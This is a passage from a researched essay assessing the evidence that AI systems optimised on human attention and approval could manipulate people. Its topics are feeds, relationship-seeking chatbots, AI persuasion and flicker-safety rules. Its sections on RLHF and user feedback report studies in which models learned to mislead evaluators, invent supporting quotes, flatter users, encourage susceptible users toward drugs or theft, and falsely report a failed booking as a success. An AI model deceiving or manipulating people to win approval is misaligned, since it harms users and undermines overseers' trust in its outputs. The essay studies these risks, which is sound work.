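The findings make it somewhat more likely that AI systems could produce super-stimuli by exaggerating things people already respond to. They give little support to the more alarming idea that a computer could find a meaningless-looking pattern that controls whoever sees it. People discussing AI risk often conflate the two ideas.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both of the main studies of how perturbations affect people, has connected them to manipulation. In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023), he put targeted manipulation of humans first in a list of his top fears, although he expected AI to do far more good than harm. Three months later, in a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he said that he sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours and then wonders what he has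 just done. He pointed out that Twitter only rearranges existing content, and thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could generate video, audio and text live, aimed at his own brain and informed by his online history. He offered adversarial examples as a possible precedent for such precise control, reported the bias of 2 to 3 percent in people's choices, and concluded that we should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli".

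He also tried the experiment on his audience, showing them one copy of a picture perturbed toward "cat" and another perturbed toward "truck", both at an epsilon of 2. By his estimate, about 50 percent more hands went up for the "cat" copy, a 60-40 split. This effect is far stronger than the one in his data, but the audience judged only one pair and could presumably see one another's hands.

### What the argument needs

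Getting from a small bias in forced choices to manipulative super-stimuli takes at least five premises:

1. Changes computed on a model also shift people's responses.
2. The shift is large enough to matter, or would be with better models or enough people.
3. The method works on what people want, believe and do, and not only on what they say a picture shows.
4. People cannot protect themselves by noticing, adapting or leaving.
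5. Someone has the means and a reason to make such stimuli.

Experiments have established only the first of these, and mainly for pictures. Support for the rest comes largely from arguments that predate the talk and do not depend on perturbations.

### Candy bars, values and scissor statements

*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts with the candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate. Taste used to be a fair guide to which foods were healthy, but manufacturers then found a food that tastes better than any natural one and isn't healthy. Yudkowsky compares the candy bar to a data point far outside a training set.

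He argues that competition gives companies a motive to make super-stimuli. If a company can make its video game 5 percent more addictive, he suggests, it may take half of a competitor's customers. These figures are illustrations, not data. A company that stopped before its players lost their jobs and could no longer pay would lose customers to one that didn't. He mentions at least three people who died after playing online games for days without rest, but concedes that such cases were exceptions. His argument doesn't require hidden signals or even AI, which would only speed up a search that food and game companies already carry out by hand.

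Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, extended the worry from appetites to values in 2018. A classifier can be right on nearly every input that resembles its training data and badly wrong elsewhere. People's values also formed in a limited range of circumstances, so their judgments outside that range may be close to random. An AI system with good intentions could run into this problem by accident, because trying to find out what people like most is in effect searching for adversarial examples to their values.

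Searching for the highest-rated options makes rare errors common. To use invented numbers, suppose that one option in 100,000 is truly wonderful, and that one in 1,000 is harmful but seems just as wonderful to the people judging it. Someone who considers a few dozen options in a lifetime will probably never meet either kind. A system that searches a million options will find about 10 wonderful ones and 1,000 harmful ones, all rated equally high, so a choice from the top of its list will be harmful about 99 percent of the time.

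Wei Dai also expected people to use AI systems to deliberately change one another's values, and thought that attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target has changed their mind, but a defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to specify the difference.

Critics raised two good objections. The first is that a classifier's answer can be checked against what the picture shows, but there is no outside standard for checking a person's values. Wei Dai answered that some responses to strange situations are so arbitrary that it would be odd to count them as what the person really values. The second is that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very unlike the ones humans evolved in, while networks fail on pictures almost identical to their training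 data. Wei Dai replied that reasoning and intuition often go wrong in the same direction, and that some very persuasive arguments are false.

Hardly anyone in that exchange denied that people behave badly on some inputs. The participants disagreed about how common those inputs are and how easily a search would find them. The experiments on perception do not settle either question.

Alexander (2018), a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined a super-stimulus made only of words in his short story *Sort by Controversial*. In the story, a company trains a network on 1.7 billion online comments to predict controversy, and the staff then have it write its own statements. Two of four colleagues find one statement, about the design of their own software, obviously right, while the other two find it obviously wrong, and they argue furiously. The narrator warns readers who plan to stay calm that they cannot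 rule out an issue on which they, too, would find the other side intolerable.

The story is fiction and offers no evidence that such sentences exist. The forum post *real life sort by controversial* contains statements apparently written by a chatbot. One commenter complained that the statements merely took sides in well-known controversies in obnoxious language, though this is one reader's opinion rather than a test. The story is still a useful example of a super-stimulus that involves no error of perception, since everyone in the room reads the sentence correctly.

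### What a two-point shift does to a population

The most obvious objection to drawing any alarming conclusion from subtle perturbations is that their effects are small and appear in forced choices. Veerabadran and colleagues reply that an influence too weak to matter for an individual can still be reliable across a population. A computer makes the perturbations automatically and can aim them at a chosen result, so someone could apply them on a very large scale. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any practical consequence.

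A reliable effect can still be small. If a million people each choose between two options they are equally likely to pick, chance alone will typically move the share choosing either option by about 0.05 percentage points. A shift of 2 points would be unmistakable in a group that large, even though it is small.

Most choices are not tied, and a push of fixed strength moves a lopsided choice less. Psychologists measure the strength of such a push by its sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), which is the average difference between two options divided by the random fluctuation in a person's impression of one of them. If both impressions fluctuate equally, which is the equal-variance assumption, then

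P(predicted option) = Φ(d′/√2)

A score of 52 percent gives a d′ of about 0.07. The earlier figure of 0.05 for the same score is the push divided by the fluctuation in the difference between the two copies, which is √2 times the fluctuation in a single copy. If someone would choose option A with probability *p* without the push, the push raises that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.05).

| Chance of choosing A without the push | Chance with the push | Extra choices of A per million people |
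|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 20,000 |
| 80% | 81.4% | 13,700 |
| 92% | 92.7% | 7,200 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 1,300 |

In a hypothetical election, 10 percent of voters are equally likely to vote for candidate A or B, 45 percent have a 99 percent chance of voting for A, and 45 percent have a 99 percent chance of voting for B. A push toward A that reached every voter would gain A about 3,200 votes per million, or 0.3 percentage points. This would be enough to decide a very close election, but not most others.

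Even that estimate depends on three assumptions. The effect would have to be as strong when people choose a candidate as when they choose the more cat-like of two omelette images, and no experiment supports that. It would also have to act at the moment of voting, and the other side could not be using the same method, since equal effects in opposite directions cancel.

The estimate would be too low if the effects of repeated exposures added up. If 20 perturbed pictures each moved a viewer by the same amount and none of the effect faded, a tied choice would go to A 84 percent of the time. If each effect faded before the next picture, the figure would stay at 52 percent. The experiments cannot distinguish these cases because participants always judged pictures that were still on the screen or had just disappeared. Veerabadran and colleagues cite research on priming, in which people's surroundings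 influence their later thoughts without their knowing why, but several of the best-known results in that field have failed to replicate.

The separate network scored 85.3 percent, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.48, about 21 times the human value. The comparison is crude, because the network always gives the same answer to a given picture and its misses come from differences between pictures. If people were as susceptible as the network, the effect would be serious, but someone who would otherwise choose A 1 percent of the time would still choose it only about 10 percent of the time.

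### Could an attacker do better than the experimenters?

Nobody can compute a brain's gradients, which makes an attack harder but does not limit its effect to two percentage points. Attackers can use models as substitutes for the brain, and better substitutes have already produced larger effects. Images made with robustified guide models shifted people's answers far more than images made with standard ones, though perhaps by turning the picture into one of the target animal. Dezfouli and his colleagues steered people's choices with a small model of how people learn from rewards.

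An attacker could also measure people's responses directly instead of using the model. This takes a lot of data when the effect is small. If people choose a picture 52 percent of the time rather than half the time, the attacker needs about 4,900 choices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If people choose it 60 percent of the time, about 190 choices are enough.

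Someone who collects a million responses a day could therefore run about 200 tests a day for the smaller effect, or 5,000 for the larger one. If they had only one target, who gave 100 responses a day, each test would take seven weeks for the smaller effect and two days for the larger. Trial and error on people thus quickly finds strong effects, such as which jokes, faces or headlines work. It tends to miss faint ones, such as those of subtle pixel patterns, especially when the attacker wants to tailor the stimulus to one person.

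Simulations based on monkey recordings suggest another obstacle, which is that no fixed perturbation works on every picture. This is only a minor obstacle to the scenario in Sohl-Dickstein's talk, because a system that generates each picture from scratch doesn't need a perturbation that can be reused. The designer would still not know where the viewer will look, but that matters much less for a picture whose whole content is appealing than for precise control of neurons.

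### Noticing and looking away

People can refuse a stimulus once they notice what it does to them. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made this point. One wrote that someone who finds candy bars too tempting can look for a workplace without a vending machine. Another had never bought the online game World of Warcraft because they expected to become addicted to it. If enough customers think this way, a game that becomes too gripping will lose sales. One commenter added that, in economists' models, tools for self-control are generally enough unless people underestimate their problem.

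That exception may be common. Other commenters observed that treatment for addiction usually starts with people admitting that they had underestimated it, and that supermarkets put candy beside the checkout, where customers can't avoid it. One said that when distilled liquor arrived in a new place, several generations of serious abuse often followed before people partly adapted. These are readers' observations rather than studies, but they suggest that people can be slow to adapt and suffer serious harm in the meantime. Adaptation might be slower still with a generative system, which, unlike a candy bar, could change its output as soon as people began to tire of it.

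Yudkowsky also argued that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. That theory was popular in psychology at the time but has since done badly in large replication studies. His broader point doesn't depend on it, because refusing can be unpleasant or inconvenient even if willpower never runs out.

Looking away doesn't protect people from an influence they don't notice. As Elsayed and Mozer point out, there is plenty of evidence that perceptual signals too weak for people to notice can still guide their choices. So far, though, the changes that were hardest to notice also had the weakest effects, and researchers mostly had to make changes that people could see or hear to get strong ones. The clearest exception is the game with two squares, in which the adversary steered people's choices over many rounds without showing them anything unusual.

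### If a perturbation works on people, does it have to mean something?

The transfer experiments are often cited as support for the fear of "hacking" people, but they are evidence against one intuition behind it, that a brain has so many intricately connected neurons that some input must exist to set off almost any reaction. An artificial network is wired differently from a brain, so a perturbation that exploited accidents of the network's wiring should have no particular effect on a person. If transfer instead relies on patterns that networks and people have both learned, a perturbation toward "cat" works because it makes the picture very slightly more like a cat.

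The effects of robustified networks fit this account. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial examples and AI safety, argues that attacking a truly robust classifier means looking for the smallest change that alters what a picture looks like to people. In an experiment it describes, Aleksander Madry and colleagues attacked a network trained to withstand attacks on handwritten digits. The attack mostly failed until they allowed changes with an L2 length of around 4, which no longer looked like noise. It erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle of the left side of an 8 to make a 3, though some meaningless speckle remained.

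A perturbation that people can interpret is also harder to hide. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's ability to guess a machine's answer to an adversarial image might help defend machines against such attacks. That would work only for some images, since Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with the machine dropped to near chance when they controlled which images and answer choices they used.

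These findings count against the kind of arbitrary hack Sohl-Dickstein imagined, in which a system could make him buy whatever brand of soda it named. Fur and whiskers appear with cats in millions of photographs, so a network can learn that pattern and people may respond to a trace of it. No comparable pattern of pixels is associated with deciding to buy a soda. The closest equivalent is a picture that makes the soda look cold and delicious, which advertisers have long known how to make.

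Arbitrary hacks are unsupported, but this reasoning does not prove that they are impossible. Every perturbation in the transfer experiments came from an artificial network, so the experiments could find only weaknesses that people share with networks. When Ponce and his colleagues used the responses of monkey neurons to guide a search for images that excited those neurons, some of the most effective images matched no obvious category. But the study did not show that these images could change what an animal wants, which would take much more than exciting a cell.

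A stimulus with an ordinary meaning can still be harmful. Sugar means food, and a smile usually means goodwill. *The age of superstimuli* (2018), a blog essay, says that most superstimuli get their power by amplifying something people evolved to respond to. If so, the shared meaning that weakens the case for a hack is also what a super-stimulus amplifies. A network that has learned from enormous numbers of human pictures and sentences has learned much about what people find cute, frightening or infuriating, and a designer can use it to produce more material with those qualities.

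The laboratory evidence bears on this kind of super-stimulus, but it is mixed on how far exaggeration can go. Designed images made some monkey neurons respond more strongly than any photograph the researchers tried, and altering pictures roughly doubled the odds that people would remember them. In the human amygdala, however, designed images did no better than the best of 72,000 ordinary photographs, and gull chicks lost interest in the rod when it became too thick. The best natural examples may already bring some responses close to their maximum.

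An AI system could change people's behaviour without exceeding that maximum. Someone who browses photographs at random will rarely come across one of the best in 72,000. A system that could find or generate one that strong every time would provide an experience that does not occur naturally. On present evidence, a constant supply of very good ordinary content is a more plausible super-stimulus than a single image stronger than any natural one, although these experiments did not test whether people would keep watching even when it harmed them.

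## What happens when AI systems are optimised on human attention and approval?

Optimising AI systems on attention makes them hold people's attention slightly longer, and optimising them on approval wins them more of it, sometimes undeservedly. Few of the measured effects are large. The largest come from persuasive chatbots, which seem to have an advantage over people mainly because they can say more in a short time.

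Calling all of these systems super-stimuli would hide the differences between them. A system may instead succeed by doing what a capable person could do, or by supplying more material, or supplying it faster, than any person could.

### Search by feedback

A system can search for effective content without any model of the brain. It shows people different things, records how they respond, and then shows more of whatever worked. Write π(x | u) for the probability that the system shows content *x* to user *u*, θ for the weights that determine this probability, and R(x, u) for the response its owner records, such as seconds watched or a thumbs-up. The direction in which to adjust the weights to raise the average response is

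E[R(x, u) · ∇ log π(x | u)]

where E is the average over the content shown and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Someone attacking an image classifier instead uses the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels of *x*, which requires access to the network that is responding. The formula above contains no derivative of *R*. All the calculus concerns the system's own weights, and the person only has to supply one number at a time.

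Optimising a chatbot on user approval can turn a small average preference into nearly uniform behaviour. In an invented example, a chatbot starts by writing warm replies half the time and plain ones otherwise. Users approve of 60 percent of the warm replies and 50 percent of the plain ones. Each update widens the gap between the chatbot's scores for "warm" and "plain" by 0.10 × p(1 − p) times a step size, where *p* is the current probability of a warm reply. With a step size of 4, the first update raises *p* from 50 to 52.5 percent. After about 60 updates, *p* reaches 95 percent, although nine users in ten would have reacted the same way to either kind of reply.

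This kind of search needs many responses, so it finds strong effects much more easily than faint ones. It also can't discover content the system never tries, and it improves only what its owner records. Companies often reduce the need for responses by training a reward model, which predicts people's reactions and can score any number of candidates without showing them to anyone. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on a model of human choices for the same reason. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to produce AdLlama, a language model that writes advertisements.

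### Feeds that select existing videos

A short-video feed is the most familiar example of a search guided by feedback. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok starts inferring new users' interests from signals such as how long they watch, instead of asking whom they want to follow.

Companies test changes to a feed by giving the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another. The gains in viewing time are tiny. *PROMISE* (2026) tested a new recommender on about 20 million users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, for a week. Watch time rose by 0.43 percent, which is about half a minute for someone who watches for two hours a day. Total time in the app rose by 0.12 percent. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) found gains of 0.10 to 0.13 percent from each of three changes, in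 month-long tests with tens of millions of daily users per group. *NEXT* (2026) reported a gain of 0.53 percent on a platform with about 100 million users.

These figures understate the total effect of optimisation, because each compares a new feed with one that engineers had already optimised. If a company increased viewing time by 0.4 percent every week and none of the gains faded, viewing time would be 23 percent higher after a year. At 0.1 percent a week, it would be 5 percent higher. Nobody can tell from tests lasting a few weeks whether such gains persist and add up.

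Comparisons with an unoptimised feed show larger effects. In a ten-day test on publishers' websites, *Every Article Deserves a Video* (2026) found that visitors watched for 19 percent longer when the video platform Dailymotion matched videos to the article's subject than when it chose them at random. But the system did not match videos using viewers' past reactions, so the gain shows the value of ordinary relevance.

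A feed can become more engaging without taking more of people's time. In *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), better prediction of watch time raised the number of videos per session from 28.5 to 31.2 and cut skips within the first three seconds by 6 percent. Total viewing time did not change. If the number of sessions also stayed the same, people spent about 9 percent less time on each video on average.

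Recommenders can optimise for satisfaction without reducing viewing. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained partly on users' questionnaire answers. In a week-long test, reported satisfaction and watch time both rose. Satisfaction and attention may still conflict for some users or over longer periods.

The videos are far from irresistible. Coimbra Vieira, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that the share of TikTok videos people watch to the end rarely exceeds 60 percent and hardly changes over time, although one might expect it to grow as the feed adapts to them. This fits the idea that a feed holds people's attention through volume and competent selection, since anyone who loses interest in one video can swipe to another.

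### Do people lose control of their viewing?

People spend more time on things they value, so longer viewing alone does not show a loss of control. Researchers can get better evidence by changing or interrupting the feed and then observing what people choose.

In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers gave some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, an incentive to turn off personalisation for four weeks. Others received an incentive to stop using the app altogether. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin significantly less than a control group, reported working or studying more efficiently, and had a lower opinion of the app. Those who had stopped using it returned to their normal level of use and reported worse mental health.

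The lower use after personalisation could mean that a tailored feed had kept people watching more than they wanted to, or that the feed had become worse at serving them after four weeks without their data. The finding on mental health makes it hard to call the app simply harmful.

Two experiments from 2026 tested ways to interrupt people who were scrolling or watching videos. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared a pop-up message, a vibration and a visual effect as interruptions to endless scrolling. The pop-up led people to stop soonest, especially those with low self-control, but it quickly lost its influence on anyone who ignored it. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) periodically showed 84 people in a laboratory their own face from a live camera, a selfie, their name or a black screen. Cues that reminded people of themselves helped them stop watching. The black screen was intended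 as a control, but people wanted to use it most, partly because it faintly reflected their face.

These results suggest that some scrolling is inattentive, since a reminder should make little difference to people who have decided to scroll. They also suggest that inattentive scrolling is fairly easy to stop, at least among people who have agreed to take part in a study, since a brief interruption is often enough.

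Much of the public discussion relies on correlations. YPulse's *Once TikTok’s algorithm learns users’ vibe* (2025) summarises a Washington Post analysis of nearly 15 million videos watched by over 1,000 TikTok users. Their average daily watch time roughly doubled in six months. The analysis had no comparison group, so the increase could have been due to the feed, a growing habit or the kind of person who volunteers their data.

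A review from the University of Bayreuth covered 42 studies with nearly 30,000 participants and linked short videos to poorer attention, anxiety, depression and addiction-like behaviour. But according to ABP Live's *Why You Can't Stop Scrolling*, a republished Deutsche Welle report, the review's lead author thinks there is not enough evidence to say that the platforms cause "brainrot" or extreme dopamine effects. People who are already anxious or distracted may simply watch more. In the same report, the neuroscientist Ben Rein describes a TikTok feed as "a system running thousands of tiny experiments on you". His phrase accurately describes search by feedback, but it does not establish how strong the feed's effect is.

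Platforms could answer the causal question because they already run large randomised tests. Tubefilter (2026) reports that TikTok tested ways to avoid showing people long runs of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness. Without telling the public, the company reportedly kept about 15 million users on the default feed as a control group. A smaller independent study, *Social Media Viewership Experiment* (Noy and Rao, 2026), may help. It is registered for September 2026 and randomly varies the mix of TikTok videos people see, measuring their engagement with each one.

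### Video made to order

A feed that selects existing videos can only show what people have uploaded. Suppose the appeal of videos to one viewer follows a bell curve. In a catalogue of a million videos, the most appealing is typically about 4.8 standard deviations above the average. Making the catalogue a hundred times larger raises this to about 5.7, an improvement of less than a fifth. A generator that just adds more videos of the same quality therefore offers little to a platform that already has millions. To offer more, it would have to use viewers' responses to make its videos more appealing on average.

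Generating videos with AI makes this kind of learning easier, because an engineer can keep a scene the same and vary only the face, the pace or the first two seconds, much as Tinbergen varied his cardboard gulls. These features are harder to separate in a feed of uploaded videos, which usually differ from each other in many ways at once.

Developers have begun to combine generation with optimisation. *AgenticGen* (2026), for example, uses rewards to guide the generation of video advertisements. But no experiment seems to have measured whether video optimised on viewers' responses keeps them watching longer than the best human-made video, or makes it harder for them to stop. Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) describes a surge of repetitive, low-quality and sometimes violent generated videos aimed at children. The problem here is volume,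 since these videos can crowd out good cartoons without being more gripping.

Evidence from text suggests that a generator needs feedback from real users to learn what engages them. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written answers with 1.17 million real answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the real answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models from four families to write an answer for each level, and scored all the answers on logic, emotional appeal and expressive style.

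To increase engagement, the language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real votes correlated more with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and slightly negatively with explicit logic. A formula fitted to the AI-written answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the intended engagement ranking of other AI-written answers, but −0.07 with the ranking of real answers. When asked to judge real answers directly, the language models picked the one with the most votes out of four only 8 to 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

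Votes are an imperfect measure, because they also depend on who wrote an answer and how early it appeared. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people which of two answers they would like or endorse. Participants preferred the unedited AI answer to a matched real one 60 percent of the time, even though they judged it less human-like in 93 percent of comparisons. The language models were therefore poor at predicting votes on these sites but good at writing answers that people approve of when asked. A company that wanted votes would have to train on vote data, which the large platforms have in abundance.

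### Relationship-seeking chatbots

Approval can also change as people get used to something. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a bond with users and followed the users for a month. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one was formal and cold.

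The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers *v* that they added to the internal activity *h* of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model:

h → h + λv

The study used five values of λ, from −1 (most avoiding) to +1 (most seeking). In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the model's behaviour changed steadily with λ and that its replies remained coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table shows how the seeking versions differed from the avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

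| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for the seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for the seeking versions |
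| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. In addiction, wanting can persist as liking declines. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern. Users found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over time, but grew sadder about parting from them. After a month, these chatbots had not detectably improved users' emotional or social health.

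The study measured wanting mostly through reported sadness and intentions, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also scheduled the conversations, so they did not observe whether people would have kept returning on their own. At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. This share did not differ significantly between the seeking and avoiding versions when averaged over doses.

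The researchers also classified individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. They describe the 23 percent whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose in 68 percent of people and liking fell in 41 percent, so about 28 percent would fit that description if the two trends were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

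Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and were lower at a λ of 1, much as gull chicks preferred a rod of moderate thickness. The study didn't compare the chatbot with human company, so it can't show that the chatbot was a super-stimulus, and differences of 5 to 10 points are modest. But it does show how search by feedback could lead developers toward such a chatbot. Developers commonly train on ratings of single conversations, and users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, though most of that advantage had gone by the twentieth.

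Kirk and colleagues tested 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose with release date, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like their own chatbot when its relationship-seeking level (λ) was set to about 0.28, which is more than halfway from neutral to the level with the strongest effects.

### Learning to seem right

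In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to score well with the reward model. A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it looks. If raters approve of some wrong answers, training can teach the language model to produce more like them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a language model's work. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program. RLHF barely improved the accuracy of the answers or programs, but people approved of them more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before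 and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model invented supporting quotations for its answers and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique on the ICLR Blogposts site, found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the stories, so it could not reward correct answers. In a rerun, the trained language model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

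When the critics used a newer language model and supplied the full stories, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the problem disappeared. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. Evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but that result shows what happens when a system has little chance of winning approval by being right. It is unclear how often ordinary training creates that situation.

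### Telling users what they want to hear

The critics accept that optimising on approval can mislead people, and say it has already done so in products trained on feedback from their own users. Unlike paid raters, users often have a personal stake in the answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on replies that simulated users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

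Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with almost everyone else. A hypothetical example shows how such targeting raises approval. Suppose honest advice pleases 80 percent of ordinary users and 40 percent of susceptible ones, while flattery pleases 30 and 90 percent respectively. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, honesty toward everyone wins approval 79.2 percent of the time, flattering everyone wins it 31.2 percent of the time, and flattering only the susceptible users wins it 80.2 percent of the time. The company would see average approval one percentage point higher than with honesty toward everyone, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong.

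Susceptible users were easier to target in this experiment than they would be in practice. A language model supplied the feedback, and the researchers had a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, add hints that these users were gullible or overly dependent to their descriptions. Real users seldom say this about themselves, though months of conversation might reveal it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and validated users' doubts and anger so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped to weaken the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Early tests with users had looked favourable. Training on feedback had worked as designed, but the ratings rewarded responses that pleased people.

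Neither the simulations nor the GPT-4o episode involved a super-stimulus. Many users found GPT-4o's praise ridiculous, and flatterers and swindlers have always used these techniques. But a single training run can now give the same habit to a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people.

### Persuading better than the experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of how well AI and skilled people persuade. In four experiments, 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI system. In the first three, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

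| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

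The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. The highest estimate for any individual was still 4 points below the AI average.

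The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted this effect less well. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

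Claims may not fully explain the AI systems' advantage in these debates. The limit changed both message length and response time, and people who waited 92 seconds for a short reply also enjoyed the conversation less. Still, the advantage is best described as sheer volume. At human speed, the systems were as skilled as an elite debater, which is impressive but not a super-stimulus.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. The experiment did not include an AI system limited to human speed, so it is less clear that volume explains this threefold difference. The researchers had also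 told the AI system to explain what each donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in earlier research. Canvassers might do better in person, and people may be harder to persuade when more than a pound is at stake.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effects.

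The researchers also used existing models with instructions based on earlier findings, and did not train them on the participants' responses. The results therefore show what general ability achieves without search by feedback. They have released only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive model.

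## What could protect people from optimised stimuli?

Regulators already protect viewers from one kind of harmful image, flashing or striped pictures that trigger epileptic seizures. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television flickered between large red and blue fields about 12 times a second, and 685 children went to hospital. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76 percent of the cases were first seizures.

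### A pattern that broadcasters can measure

Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, explain that a photosensitive seizure begins when enough neurons in the visual cortex fire together in a regular rhythm. Flashes and bold stripes can set up that rhythm, and a larger flashing area excites more of the cortex. Doctors can test for the sensitivity by flashing lights at a person while recording the brain's electrical activity. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* cautions that the exact mechanisms are still unclear. Regulators could still write a rule, because they only had to know which properties of a picture can trigger seizures.

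The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes limits for television in its *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023). The table gives the main ones. A sequence or pattern counts as potentially harmful only if it meets every condition in its column. The stripe figures are extra guidance that some countries use.

| Property | Flashes | Stripes |
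|---|---|---|
| Difference in screen brightness (when the darker part is below 160 cd/m²) | 20 cd/m² or more | 20 cd/m² or more |
| Number | More than three flashes in one second | More than five light-dark pairs |
| Share of the screen | More than 25% | More than 40% if still, 25% if they flash or change direction |
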